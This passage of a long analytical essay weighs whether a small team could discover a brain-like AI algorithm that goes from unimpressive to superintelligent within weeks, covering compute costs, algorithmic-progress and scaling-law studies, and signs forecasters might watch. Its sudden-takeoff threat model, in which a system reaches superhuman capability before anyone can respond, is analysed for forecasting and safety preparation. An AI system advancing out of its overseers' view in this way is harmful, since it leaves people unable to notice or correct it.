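| A lifetime at a thousandth of the brain's efficiency | $3\times10^{26}$ | $200 million | 950 years |

Byrnes's guess is about 15 times lower than the lifetime figure, and it fits his expectation that training on ten H100s would take a couple of weeks. But these figures are prices for one successful run by someone who already knows the algorithm, and finding it would take many failed runs. A startup with a billion dollars could pay for 5,000 lifetime-sized attempts at the 2025 price, while a graduate student could hardly pay for one. Cheap computing therefore helps the well-funded outsiders of the previous section more than it helps individuals working alone.

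Two commenters also questioned whether the lifetime figure is the right measure. One asked why it should leave out the very long evolutionary search that produced the newborn's brain. Greenblatt gives that search some weight, but less than he gives a lifetime, because he thinks evolution is an extremely inefficient way to search. The other objected that counting arithmetic operations makes graphics processors look better than they are. The brain has an enormous number of long-distance connections, and moving data may be harder for a chip than doing arithmetic. If so, a gaming card could match the brain's operations per second and still be far less capable.

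### Whether there is anything to find

The obvious objection is that, with so much money and talent going into AI, somebody would already have found a far better method. Byrnes concedes that technologies with huge profit potential rarely turn out to have been available for years before anyone noticed. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and a new shape of baseball bat. Those examples are weak, since far fewer people were looking for a better suitcase than are looking for better AI. Causal inference, which he also cites, is a closer comparison. Researchers were confused for decades about how to separate causes from correlations, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a simple framework. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that mathematicians had by then failed to settle for more than 160 years, despite a million-dollar prize.

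A more technical objection is that alternatives to the transformer, including Mamba, RWKV and xLSTM, perform about as well as transformers but not clearly better. One commenter took this as a sign of a shared bottleneck, with most gains coming from scale whatever the design. Another replied that the bottleneck might lie in the overall approach. The reply has some force, because these alternatives change only the structure of the network. Their similar performance is fairly good evidence that rearranging layers won't produce a leap, but much weaker evidence about a system with a different objective and learning rule, which is what Byrnes has in mind.

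The brain's algorithm may also be fairly similar to that of today's language models. The same commenter cited Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning and believes that machine learning has already found many of the cortex's secrets. Someone who had modelled the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suggested that the cortex builds a predictive model of the world much as a transformer does, and that language models mainly lack the other parts. In that case AGI might be a language model with extra components, and the companies with the best language models would have a head start. Byrnes answers that AI researchers already know about those other parts, such as learning from errors in predicted reward, and use them where they help.

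People seem to learn quickly, which is a common reason for believing that AI is missing an algorithm. A teenager learns to drive in about 30 hours, while self-driving cars need vastly more practice. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) disputes the comparison, because the teenager is adding driving to nearly two decades of general experience. Byrnes accepted that the comparison was unfair, but said his own point was that AGI in his sense does not exist yet. That is a much more modest claim to fall back on, because a missing capability might require either a new algorithm or more of the kind of training that language models already get.

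### How good the first version would be

Greenblatt's main reply to *Foom & Doom 1* is that even if a radically better algorithm exists, the first group to find it would probably find a poor version. He expects early versions to need roughly a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts, as in the last row of the table. A frontier laboratory could manage a training run of that size, but a small group could not. Greenblatt therefore thinks that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much bigger cluster will have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research.

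Another commenter reached a similar conclusion from biology. Evolution works through small changes that must each be useful, so the brain's algorithm may combine as many as 20 separate innovations. A team that had found half of them might already have something valuable, such as an AGI that is very expensive to run or one with the abilities of an unskilled worker, and that would alert everyone else. But engineers who copy a finished machine piece by piece may find that nothing works until they add the last piece, even if the original inventors built it up gradually.

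Byrnes makes much the same argument. He accepts that a brain-like system would work badly before it worked well, but he thinks few people would pay attention at that stage because the system would look unimpressive beside existing language models. He also thinks its developers would remove the worst inefficiencies during this stage to save themselves time. In his view, any problem that could still keep the system from becoming ASI would already have kept it from doing anything that language models can't.

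Greenblatt thinks developers would get useful results earlier by combining the new method with imitation of human text. Byrnes doubts that this would help. He gives the example of Alice, who asks Bob what he means when she doesn't understand something he says. He argues that a device in her brain that made her repeat Bob's words in similar situations would interfere with her learning. Greenblatt replies that people learn a lot from one another's behaviour, and that a machine could make better use of such data than a brain because it can absorb much more. Developers would have a reason to try, and current frontier models already combine imitation with RL.

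Computer Go gives a rough idea of how much more compute the remaining progress might take. Greenblatt estimated from the training record of AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, that moving from a skilled human level to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times more compute. If the same ratio held for advanced AI, a group that reached the skilled level on ten H100s would need between 300 and 3,000 of them to reach the strongly superhuman level in the same time. A group could rent that many, but it would no longer be a small project, and the leading laboratories would not need to rent.

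Greenblatt puts the chance of the basement scenario at about 3 percent, though he said he might go slightly higher out of respect for people who disagree. He defines it narrowly, as a team with less computing power than 32 H100s building a system that goes from unimpressive to ASI in under two weeks, before any better-resourced group has powerful AI. His estimate therefore excludes an outsider who has more computing power or takes several months. He gives around a 10 percent chance that some kind of sudden advance, worth at least two years of normal progress, will happen before AI can fully automate AI research.

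### Where past gains came from

The dispute about early versions is partly about how AI methods improve. Researchers measure this as algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated that this compute fell by a factor of roughly 22,000 between 2012 and 2023, and credited the transformer with a factor of about seven. Because such gains multiply, people compare them by their logarithms. By that measure, the transformer contributed about 20 percent of the estimated progress, and other improvements contributed the rest.

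Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a very different answer by experiment. They trained transformers of up to 29 million parameters and compared them with the older LSTMs. They also removed the later refinements from a modern transformer. Most of these refinements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. On a small model, all the changes they tested together, including the move from LSTMs, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying their separate effects.

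The switch from LSTMs to transformers was unusual because its value grew with scale. Suppose that the reducible part of a model's error falls as $aC^{-\alpha}$ for a transformer trained with compute $C$, and as $bC^{-\beta}$ for an LSTM. If the transformer needs only $C/f$ to match an LSTM trained with $C$, then setting the two errors equal gives:

$$f(C)=\left(\frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha}C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

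When $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the advantage $f$ keeps growing as budgets grow. In their experiments it rose from 7.9 times at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. By extrapolation they put it at 77 times for a typical 2017 budget, and they credit the move from LSTMs to early transformers with 352 times at 2023 budgets. On a logarithmic scale, that change makes up 72 percent of the progress they can account for. Most of the rest comes from a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data.

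The largest models in the study were thousands of times smaller than frontier models, so extrapolating to frontier scale greatly magnifies the effect of small errors in $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Researchers have also spent years tuning transformers and very little time tuning large LSTMs, so the true gap could be smaller. Still, the study supports part of Byrnes's view, since a rare change of architecture mattered far more than a long series of small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that future progress may depend on another such change.

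The dependence on scale counts against a small developer getting there first. Byrnes correctly notes, citing an older comparison of LSTMs and transformers, that different algorithms can have different scaling curves. But in this case the better algorithm helped most with large amounts of compute, and a group with a few chips would have seen only a modest gain. Gundlach and colleagues add that some future method might even look worse than its rivals until somebody trains it at scale, so an outsider could discover such a method without knowing it. Byrnes's argument requires an algorithm whose advantage is already enormous on a small machine. The study offers no precedent for one, though it does not rule one out. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats the importance of scale-dependent methods as weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to how much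 more is possible.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that this history supports his view. Relying heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, he estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the transformer itself and its correct tuning, have reduced the compute needed by about a factor of ten. He thinks much of what people call algorithmic progress is something else, including better data and engineering that keeps ever larger clusters busy. The gains from that engineering are limited because a chip cannot be more than fully used. Millidge (2025) had already made the argument about data in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, drawing on experience but giving little detailed evidence.

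Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open project that matches OpenAI's GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000, and training nanochat costs $73. He splits this 600-fold drop into plausible factors: 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. These are guesses to check whether the numbers could fit, and he says he has never trained a language model.

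Byrnes concludes that researchers get close to the limit of a given approach rather quickly. If so, a new approach would not need the thousands of person-years of tuning that Greenblatt's slower picture suggests. The evidence is suggestive at best, because language models approached their limit with a great deal of money and talent behind them, and an obscure project would have neither. Byrnes replies that brain-like AI would need little training data and such short training runs that a few people could test ideas much faster. This may be right, but it depends on the low compute estimate that he is trying to support.

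### Who invented and who profited

AlexNet is the nearest historical precedent for an upset by a small team. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and their supervisor, Geoffrey Hinton, trained an image-recognition network at the University of Toronto on two gaming graphics cards. It won that year's ImageNet competition with an error rate of about 15 percent, against 26 percent for the runner-up, and most of the field soon adopted the approach. Yann LeCun and others had worked on convolutional networks, the type AlexNet used, since the 1980s. The main difference in 2012 was the amount of data and computing power. Google bought the three researchers' new company within months.

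Eight researchers, nearly all of them at Google, published the transformer in 2017. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight graphics processors. Google used the idea widely, but OpenAI, a much smaller organisation at the time, used it to build the GPT models and then ChatGPT. OpenAI overtook the architecture's inventor, but this took five years and required Microsoft's money to pay for training.

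In January 2025, DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming about four months after OpenAI first showed o1. R1 is sometimes cited as proof that outsiders can win, but it was a transformer and followed an approach o1 had already demonstrated. DeepSeek published the weights and described its training method, so competitors benefited too. By the company's own figures, the final training run of R1's underlying model used about 2,000 chips and cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments.

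R1 is better evidence about followers. One estimate in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* is that the training compute needed for an already demonstrated capability falls by a factor of 60 a year. The paper's forecast for the following year is a factor of about 20, with a range from 2 to 200. Both estimates are far above the yearly doubling that Gundlach and colleagues find for 2012 to 2023. Unlike pioneers, followers know the goal is reachable and can often learn from a stronger model's outputs. An outsider can therefore be very close behind the frontier without any prospect of leading it.

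None of the three episodes matches what Byrnes predicts. The Toronto researchers got a surprising result on a tiny budget, but others had years to respond. If something like AlexNet happened today, a large company would most likely buy the team or copy the method in its paper.

### Whether the laboratories would take over

Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, made this argument in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026). He points out that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up. The data centres now exist, so any frontier laboratory that bet on a new idea could quickly give it enough compute to train models the size of a human brain. He also thinks AGI will probably share much of its ancestry with language models, including neural networks and deep learning, so the laboratories' existing skills and equipment would carry over. If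 scaling stalled, he expects a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried out proposals they already had.

Alexander himself says that frontier laboratories will not risk a new paradigm while language models keep improving, and an outsider could use that time to get ahead. The opportunity is probably smaller than he implies, since several laboratories already study alternatives. Byrnes answers the adoption argument by saying that compute would not decide who gets there first. A company with a hundred thousand chips gains less from them if ten are enough, and he thinks the final stage of development could be too short for anyone to catch up.

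He also expects the crucial research to be toy models that people publish openly online. That makes an outsider's victory less likely, because the laboratories can read the same papers and would have to miss their importance until it was too late. Google made a milder version of this mistake when it was slow to exploit its own transformer. But a laboratory that did notice could run thousands of versions of the idea at once, and even an algorithm that needs little compute gets better with more copies and more speed. Byrnes lists both copying and speed among the ways AI could exceed a human brain.

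A discovery might also come from AI systems that work as researchers, which would give an advantage to the companies that own the best ones. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes rejected this forecast and expected language models to remain helpful tools, like programming software or a search engine. He added that he was not sure he would care if he turned out to be wrong, because the dangerous period would still begin with the new paradigm. That is a reasonable reply about danger, but if he is wrong, most of the case for outsiders getting there first fails, because they can rent a company's released models but cannot use the ones it keeps to itself.

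### Language models since June 2025

Byrnes's scenario depends on language models falling short, and they have improved a great deal since he wrote it. In February 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast Doom Debates, that "plateau" had never been the right word for what he expected, because chess engines keep getting better at chess without becoming generally intelligent. He now says that language models will never match a human brain in some respects, and that they struggle more the further a task is from their training data. He admitted that if he had been forced to guess beforehand, he would have underestimated what they could do by early 2026.

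The new version is harder to refute, but it still makes predictions, and a result in mathematics has since tested one of them. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof a day later using several checking programs. Three months before the announcement, Anthropic had reported that Claude failed to settle the hypothesis, although the attempt improved on a related result.

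Byrnes had used this same problem as his example. In *Foom & Doom 1* he imagined a critic saying that companies would surely have solved it by now if they had spent billions on it, and replied, "Maybe! But not necessarily." It was solved seventeen months later, after companies had spent the billions on general-purpose models and not on the hypothesis itself. His logical point still holds, because the problem did have a solution that very able people had missed since 1859, but the problem no longer works as an example of something that money might fail to buy.

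He had also remarked that many proofs look elegant once somebody has found them, and hoped to persuade readers that the secret of intelligence might be similar. The Riemann proof does not support that comparison. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A short proof may still exist, but so far brute persistence has succeeded where elegance had not, which is closer to how the large laboratories work than to a lone insight.

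The proof is stronger evidence against the idea that language models are stuck near what people already know, because no human had found it and no book or website contained it. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) says that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The episode therefore does not show a language model choosing and finishing a research programme alone. But Claude's contribution went well beyond what programming software or a search engine provides, and the work took place inside a frontier laboratory.

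Mathematics suits these systems unusually well because a computer can check each attempt, and the training methods of 2026 make heavy use of such checks. Searching for a better learning algorithm is somewhat similar, since a researcher can train a small model and measure how well it does. But the results are slower and noisier, and the history of the transformer suggests that a small test can miss what matters at scale. Byrnes's standard for AGI is even further from mathematics. It requires AI that can write a business plan, found a company and bring it to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help, and a proof does not settle whether language models will get there.

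Byrnes (2026), in *My AGI safety research*, published on 4 December, repeats that the brain's learning algorithm is different from language models and more powerful. It is plausible that the algorithm is different, and nobody has shown otherwise. His claim that it is more powerful was easier to defend in June 2025, when he wrote of language models' limits that "we'll find out one way or the other quite soon". If language models go on advancing as they did in 2026, an outsider will need to find a better algorithm soon, and the laboratories' own AI researchers will be looking for it too.

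## Could forecasters see it coming?

A new design could surprise people by working far better at full size than its small prototypes suggested. It could also go from obscure to powerful before anyone had time to react. Researchers have trained thousands of models that help them predict performance from small tests. But their arguments about how quickly a new design could become powerful have mostly had to rely on analogies, especially with board games.

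### What goes into a scaling law

Most forecasts of language models concern loss, the average error a model makes when it predicts the next token. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers of many sizes and found that loss fell smoothly as compute grew, roughly in proportion to $C^{-0.05}$. Researchers now often add a floor to the formula. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, write it as:

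$$L(C)=E+A\left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-\gamma}$$

Here $E$ is the error that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. $A$ is the reducible error at a reference amount of compute, $C_0$, and the exponent $\gamma$ sets how fast that error shrinks as compute grows. With an exponent of 0.05, using ten times as much compute removes about 11 percent of the reducible error.

The shape of the curve seems to be fairly universal. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) reports the same set of laws across several architectures, with exponents that depend on the details. But nobody can calculate $A$ and $\gamma$ for a new design in advance. Researchers have to train a series of models and fit the constants to the results, and those constants hold only for that combination of architecture, data and training method. Kaplan and colleagues cautioned that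 some of their constants depended on how they had split text into tokens. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) trained transformers on text generated by a series of increasingly simple language models, and the exponents shifted steadily along the series.

Forecasts also depend on the training method. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (2026) counts $r$ passes through the same layers of a looped transformer as equivalent to $r^{\varphi}$ separate sets of layers. With full training, $\varphi$ was 0.45, so four passes were equivalent to about 1.9 sets. It fell to 0.38 when the researchers traced errors back through only some of the passes, a common way to save memory. The design was the same, but a law fitted under one training method would have given the wrong forecast for the other.

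Forecasters have misjudged even the ordinary transformer. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that a developer with ten times more compute should make the model about five times larger and the data only about twice as large. Researchers corrected this in 2022, finding that both should grow by the same factor. Gundlach and colleagues cite later work that traced the mistake to small test models, an incomplete count of parameters and a poor choice in the training schedule.

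### Rankings that change with size

Kaplan and colleagues also found that LSTMs did as well as transformers on tokens near the start of a passage but fell behind on later ones. Byrnes cites this older comparison to support the idea that algorithms can have different scaling curves, but its graph plots loss against parameters, not compute. Gundlach and colleagues measured compute directly, so their experiments support him better.

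Tay, Dehghani and colleagues at Google trained ten designs, in sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters, for *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022). One was the Evolved Transformer, a variant found by automated search. It narrowly beat the standard transformer on SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding, at the two smallest sizes (66.2 to 65.3 at the larger of the two), but lost 70.5 to 74.0 at the next size up. The Performer, which uses a form of attention that needs less compute, got only 2.7 percent better at predicting text between the base and large sizes, while the standard transformer got 8.4 percent better. The standard transformer generally gained the most from extra compute, though it was not the best design at every size.

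Such rankings can also lead forecasters to dismiss an architecture that later succeeds. By the same measure in 2022, the Switch Transformer, an early mixture of experts, gained less than half as much from extra compute as the standard transformer did. Tay and colleagues noted that they had scaled up its largest version badly. Chen and colleagues cite later research predicting that mixtures of experts gain a growing advantage as budgets rise. Large developers now use them widely, and they are among the most successful changes anyone has made to the transformer.

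### Diffusion, recurrence and loops

For years the standard estimate was that a text diffusion model needs 16 times as much training compute as an ordinary language model to reach the same loss. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained about 1,700 models to check this estimate in *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models*. The older method scored a diffusion model as if it filled in the words of a text in random order, but in practice these models usually start with the words to which they assign the highest probability. When the researchers scored the same models in that order, the gap fell from 17.8 times to 12.8, so the older scoring method had accounted for more than a quarter of it.

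Most large diffusion models now write in short blocks, and some newer designs use separate parts of the network to read finished text and write new text. With both changes, the gap was 7.8 times for blocks of 32 tokens and 3.0 times for blocks of four. The old figure applies to a version of diffusion that developers have largely abandoned, so it was a weak reason to dismiss the whole approach.

In these experiments, the original kind of diffusion model has a slightly steeper curve than the ordinary language model, with an exponent of 0.0659 against 0.0618, so in principle it should overtake with enough compute. But the fitted curves, when extended, cross near $10^{37}$ FLOP, more than a hundred billion times the training compute of GPT-4. A change of 0.001 in either exponent would move the crossing by at least seven powers of ten. Wang, He and colleagues avoid such extrapolation and compare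 the designs only at compute budgets they have tested.

Shorter-range forecasts are more accurate. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that a 10-billion-parameter diffusion model trained with $10^{22}$ FLOP behaved as the researchers had predicted.

Recurrent networks have also become competitive again, which the old curves did not predict. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with xLSTM, a modernised LSTM that carries a fixed-size summary of the text, like a state-space model. In 672 training runs, with models of up to 7 billion parameters, xLSTM had the lower loss at every level of compute, across almost five powers of ten. However, the transformers followed the 2023 design of Llama 2, and Beck and several colleagues work for NXAI, which publishes the xLSTM code. Despite its lower loss, xLSTM has not reached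 the frontier. One possible reason is that loss is averaged over all tokens, which can hide poor recall of exact passages, the usual weakness of fixed-size summaries.

Many researchers have assumed that a change of architecture affects only $A$, so that the new design's advantage stays constant as budgets grow. Chen and colleagues found changes that also improve $\gamma$. They train a transformer, duplicate its middle layers partway through, and continue training the deeper network. They measure the benefit with a compute multiplier, the compute a standard transformer needs to reach a given loss divided by the compute the new design needs. The multiplier rose from 1.30 at $10^{18}$ FLOP to 1.55 at $10^{20}$. They then trained a 7.4-billion-parameter model with eight times more compute than any run used to fit the curve, and its loss was slightly lower than they had forecast.

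This is about as good as forecasting for a new design gets. Chen and colleagues project a modest multiplier of 2.7 at $10^{25}$ FLOP. They also found that running the same layers repeatedly does not by itself improve the exponent.

Results on looping depend heavily on what the researchers hold fixed. For a fixed number of parameters, *Parcae* (2026) finds that the best number of loops rises with compute, roughly as $C^{0.4}$. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) likewise finds that more loops can improve a model of a given size if it also gets more compute. When Chen and colleagues let the size vary too, the best number of passes was between one and two at every compute budget, as long as the model had fresh training text.

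A result at a single size can't settle such questions. The latent-feedback models described earlier, from *Full-bandwidth Transformer* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), matched or came close to standard transformers trained on about 1.5 times more text. All of these models had about one billion parameters, so the advantage might grow, shrink or vanish in a model a hundred times larger.

### A crossing that a small test would miss

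An invented example shows how much can depend on the exponent. Let $x$ be training compute divided by $10^{18}$ FLOP. Design A has a reducible error of $x^{-0.05}$, and design B has a reducible error of $1.2\,x^{-0.07}$. The two are equal when:

$$x^{0.02}=1.2\quad\Rightarrow\quad x=1.2^{50}\approx 9{,}100$$

The curves therefore cross near $9\times10^{21}$ FLOP.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Error of A | Error of B | Compute A needs to match B |
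|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{18}$ | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1/38 of B's |
| $10^{20}$ | 0.79 | 0.87 | 1/6 of B's |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.63 | 0.63 | About the same |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.50 | 0.46 | 6.5 times B's |

A research manager who tested both designs only at $10^{18}$ FLOP would sensibly drop B, which is 20 percent worse at that scale. The test would be accurate, but it wouldn't show how the gap changes with compute. Two more pairs of runs, at $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOP, would show B's disadvantage shrinking to 15 percent and then 9 percent.

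Even then, the date of the crossing would be hard to predict. If B's true exponent were 0.065, the curves would cross near $2\times10^{23}$ FLOP, and if it were 0.075, they would cross near $1.5\times10^{21}$. A difference of only 0.01 in the exponent would change the compute at which they cross by a factor of more than a hundred.

The size of the surprise is easier to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues cite a figure that the compute budgets of notable models grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. At that rate, a factor of 6.5 equals about 16 months of growth. A developer that had trained B in secret at $10^{24}$ FLOP would seem to jump ahead by that much. If several groups had published results for both designs at every size, the best available result would have improved smoothly, with only a slight change of slope where their curves crossed. Whether outsiders see a jump therefore depends partly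 on what developers publish.

The example also assumes that both designs have a comparable loss. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a diffusion model that predicted text less well than an ordinary language model but did better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. More radical designs may have no comparable loss. A JEPA minimises the distance between two internal representations, and a system that learns by trial and error maximises a reward. Neither quantity can be compared with next-token loss, so scaling laws are most useful for designs close to today's.

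### From "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence

Byrnes expects a radical design and very little warning. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that getting from a "seemingly irrelevant" brain-like system to ASI will take 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over zero to two years. Thirty person-years is 15 people working for two years. By his account, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to ASI, involves millions of person-years of research over the same stretch. At the low end of his range, a single training run starts out unimpressive and ends up superhuman, perhaps within the same week.

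A system that is "irrelevant" in his sense can still be useful. He compares it to probabilistic programming today, a field that most people ignore despite a few good benchmark results, a few commercial uses and some keen supporters. The system would become relevant once it could help with AI research, open up large new markets or simply seem intelligent to people.

His estimate relies on the low-compute argument from the previous section, but the amount of warning depends more on whether the system learns by imitating humans. A system that doesn't start from human text has to work everything out, and for most of its development it would look worse than a cheap chatbot. Byrnes again compares this to AlphaZero, which he says took a lot of work to get to the level of a skilled human and very little more to get far beyond it. He expects the same of a brain-like system.

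Byrnes also doubts that commercial products would provide warning. He expects such a system to be cheap to train, so its developers would not need early revenue, and their engineers' time would be better spent improving the system than preparing a weak version for customers. Safety worries might delay a release further. His best guess is that nobody will deploy the new kind of AI before it becomes ASI.

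AlphaGo Zero's training record gives him some support. Greenblatt reads it as showing that between hours 15 and 40, the program went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human player to somewhat above the best. An outsider who checked once a week would have missed the transition.

But the run came at the end of a long public effort. Greenblatt points out that Go and chess programs as a group took many years to pass through the human range, and that programs using human games and rules of thumb got fairly close to the top. People who followed computer Go had plenty of notice that machines were about to win, even if they couldn't have predicted exactly when. The developers could also track progress using Go's numerical rating, but there is no equivalent for general intelligence.

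### Naming the bottleneck

The best-known case for smooth progress comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. Byrnes expects advantages such as speed and the ability to be copied to make AI far more capable than people. A reply in Christiano's style is that developers could use these advantages before AI reaches human level, to compensate for its remaining weaknesses. For example, an AI that learns slowly might still be useful if a company could run ten thousand copies of it day and night. Increasingly useful systems would then appear one after another, each giving people warning of the next. In economic terms, Christiano forecasts that world output will double over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year.

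Byrnes replies that progress would be gradual only if some obstacle that is hard to overcome held it back. That obstacle would have to let the system do impressive work but keep it short of ASI, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one that wouldn't also have prevented the impressive work. If engineers did get stuck once they understood the brain in outline, he thinks they could find the missing tricks in the roughly 100,000 papers that neuroscientists have already written.

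Greenblatt expects early versions to be inefficient and thinks this would take a while to fix. He also denies that a simple idea leads quickly to a finished system. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, he says, but reaching that point took many years of research.

The scaling studies point to tuning as another candidate. Chen and colleagues found that one of their changes lost its improved exponent completely when they trained it with the settings of a standard transformer. To see the benefit, they had to find a separate learning rate and ratio of data to model size for each design. A brain-like system would presumably need its own settings, which nobody has experience with. It could work moderately well for a long time while people searched for better ones.

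However, a badly tuned system also looks unremarkable, as Byrnes predicts, and it could improve abruptly when somebody finds the right settings. If training runs really took two weeks on ten chips, a small team could try many of them. It is therefore fairly easy to meet Byrnes's challenge by naming a bottleneck, but much harder to show that the bottleneck would last longer than two years.

The challenge is also weaker than it sounds. Nobody has designed the system yet, and engineers usually discover a machine's limits by building it, so it is not surprising that nobody can list its defects. Byrnes's failure to think of an obstacle is a reason to take short warnings seriously, but it is not much evidence for an upper limit of two years. The smooth-progress view has a gap too, because it relies on many people noticing and using the early versions. That has been true of language models since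 ChatGPT, but a niche method with no customers might not attract the same attention.

### Guessing the date from past gaps

Byrnes estimates that the new paradigm will arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" from mid-2025, but says that nobody knows. Scott Alexander uses a more definite method in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*: Lindy's Law, the rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably continue.

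Suppose that the present is a random moment in the gap between two major advances. The share of the gap that has already passed is then equally likely to be any fraction between zero and one. If the last advance is $n$ years old and the next is more than $t$ years away, that share must be smaller than $n/(n+t)$. This gives the chance of a long wait:

$$P(\text{wait}>t)=\frac{n}{n+t}$$

If the last advance came $n$ years ago, there is an even chance of another within $n$ years. The chance of no advance within $t$ years is $n/(n+t)$, which falls to three quarters when $t=n/3$, so there is a 25 percent chance of an advance by then. Alexander dates the transformer to 2017, nine years before he wrote, and modern deep learning to 2010. He therefore gives a 25 percent chance of an advance as big as the transformer within three years, and of one as big as deep learning within about five. Those are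 roughly the dates that believers in language models give for AGI, so even someone who is sure that language models will stall can't assume that AGI is far off.

Applying the formula to past advances can't show whether it works, because it would pass whatever the history had been. In a gap of any length, the next advance is within $n/3$ years throughout the last quarter of the gap and at no other time. A person who predicted an advance within $n/3$ years at random moments would therefore be right 25 percent of the time. The formula uses no information about AI except the time since the last advance, and its odds follow from assuming that the present is a random moment in the gap.

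That assumption is doubtful because the number of AI researchers has grown enormously, which should make the next gap shorter than a random one. Alexander agrees, and treats his figures as an upper bound on the wait. The easiest discoveries may already have been made, but he argues that fields usually attract enough new researchers to offset this, so the time between advances stays about constant.

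The answer also depends on which advances count. Alexander's list of landmarks includes human feedback and chatbots in 2022 and chain of thought in 2024. Starting from 2024, the formula gives a 25 percent chance of another advance within eight months. The list also has a 43-year gap, from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 to deep learning in 2010. In 1977 the formula would have given a 25 percent chance of an advance by about 1980, 30 years before the next one came.

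Another approach is to assume that advances arrive at a constant average rate. Since 1967 the list has two at least as big as the transformer (deep learning and the transformer itself), or about one every 30 years. At that rate, the chance of another reaches 25 percent after more than eight years. Two events are very little evidence for a rate, but the formula used only one.

Greenblatt used a different method to reach a similar figure, starting from the falling price of the computation a human brain does in a lifetime. He thought this and similar reasons should not, on their own, put the chance of AGI within ten years above about 25 percent. Probably the most anyone can say is that the chance will reach 25 percent in three to ten years, which is soon enough to justify preparing.

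A new architecture can also be published long before forecasters notice that it matters. Most people learned of the transformer's importance only when they tried ChatGPT, and the next comparable idea may already be in print. Alexander would not find this very disruptive, since he expects any new paradigm to take over where language models stop and continue at the same rate. He therefore recommends extrapolating from language models even if they won't reach AGI. The invented example above only partly supports this. A new design can take over without a visible jump, but if its exponent is better, progress will then be faster than the old trend.

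### Signs worth watching

For designs that still predict text, the most useful sign is a compute multiplier that keeps rising as compute grows at least 100-fold. Researchers have to tune each design separately for the comparison, and they should test the forecast with at least one larger run. The model-growth study by Chen and colleagues meets these conditions, and its projected gain is less than threefold. A multiplier of 20 that was still rising would be a much stronger sign, and any lab with a modest budget could look for one.

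Systems that learn by trial and error need other measures. Two useful ones are how much experience a system needs to master an unfamiliar task from scratch, and whether the same design can handle many unrelated tasks without changes. A sudden drop in the experience needed would matter even if the tasks were simple. Byrnes thinks early versions might be profitable in robotics while most people still ignored them, so that industry is worth watching too.

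Independent replication separates real advances from hype, as it did with the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, but it depends on developers releasing their code. If a group that used to release its code stopped, it might have found something important, although companies also stop releasing code for ordinary commercial reasons. Economic statistics would come too late to help if Byrnes is right about the speed of development.

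Capability indices, which combine many test scores into one number for each model, work well for tracking gradual progress among language models. Most of their tests require a system to read instructions and write answers, so one that had not yet learned language would score close to zero. The indices generally cover models that companies have released, whereas Byrnes expects ASI to come before any release. A score also describes a model only as it was when tested. A system that kept learning could fail a test on Monday and pass it on Friday, with no new version for anyone to evaluate.

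These indices also rank models by capability without accounting for training compute. If a small group matched a mediocre language model with a thousandth of the training compute, its system would appear far down the list, among obsolete models.

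## Would it behave like a language model?

People would probably expect a new kind of system to act somewhat like ChatGPT or Claude, which usually understand what a request means and are mostly polite. Whether it would depends more on how it learned than on its architecture. A network with a different architecture that learned from the same human text would probably behave much like today's models, but a system that learned mainly from rewards might not.

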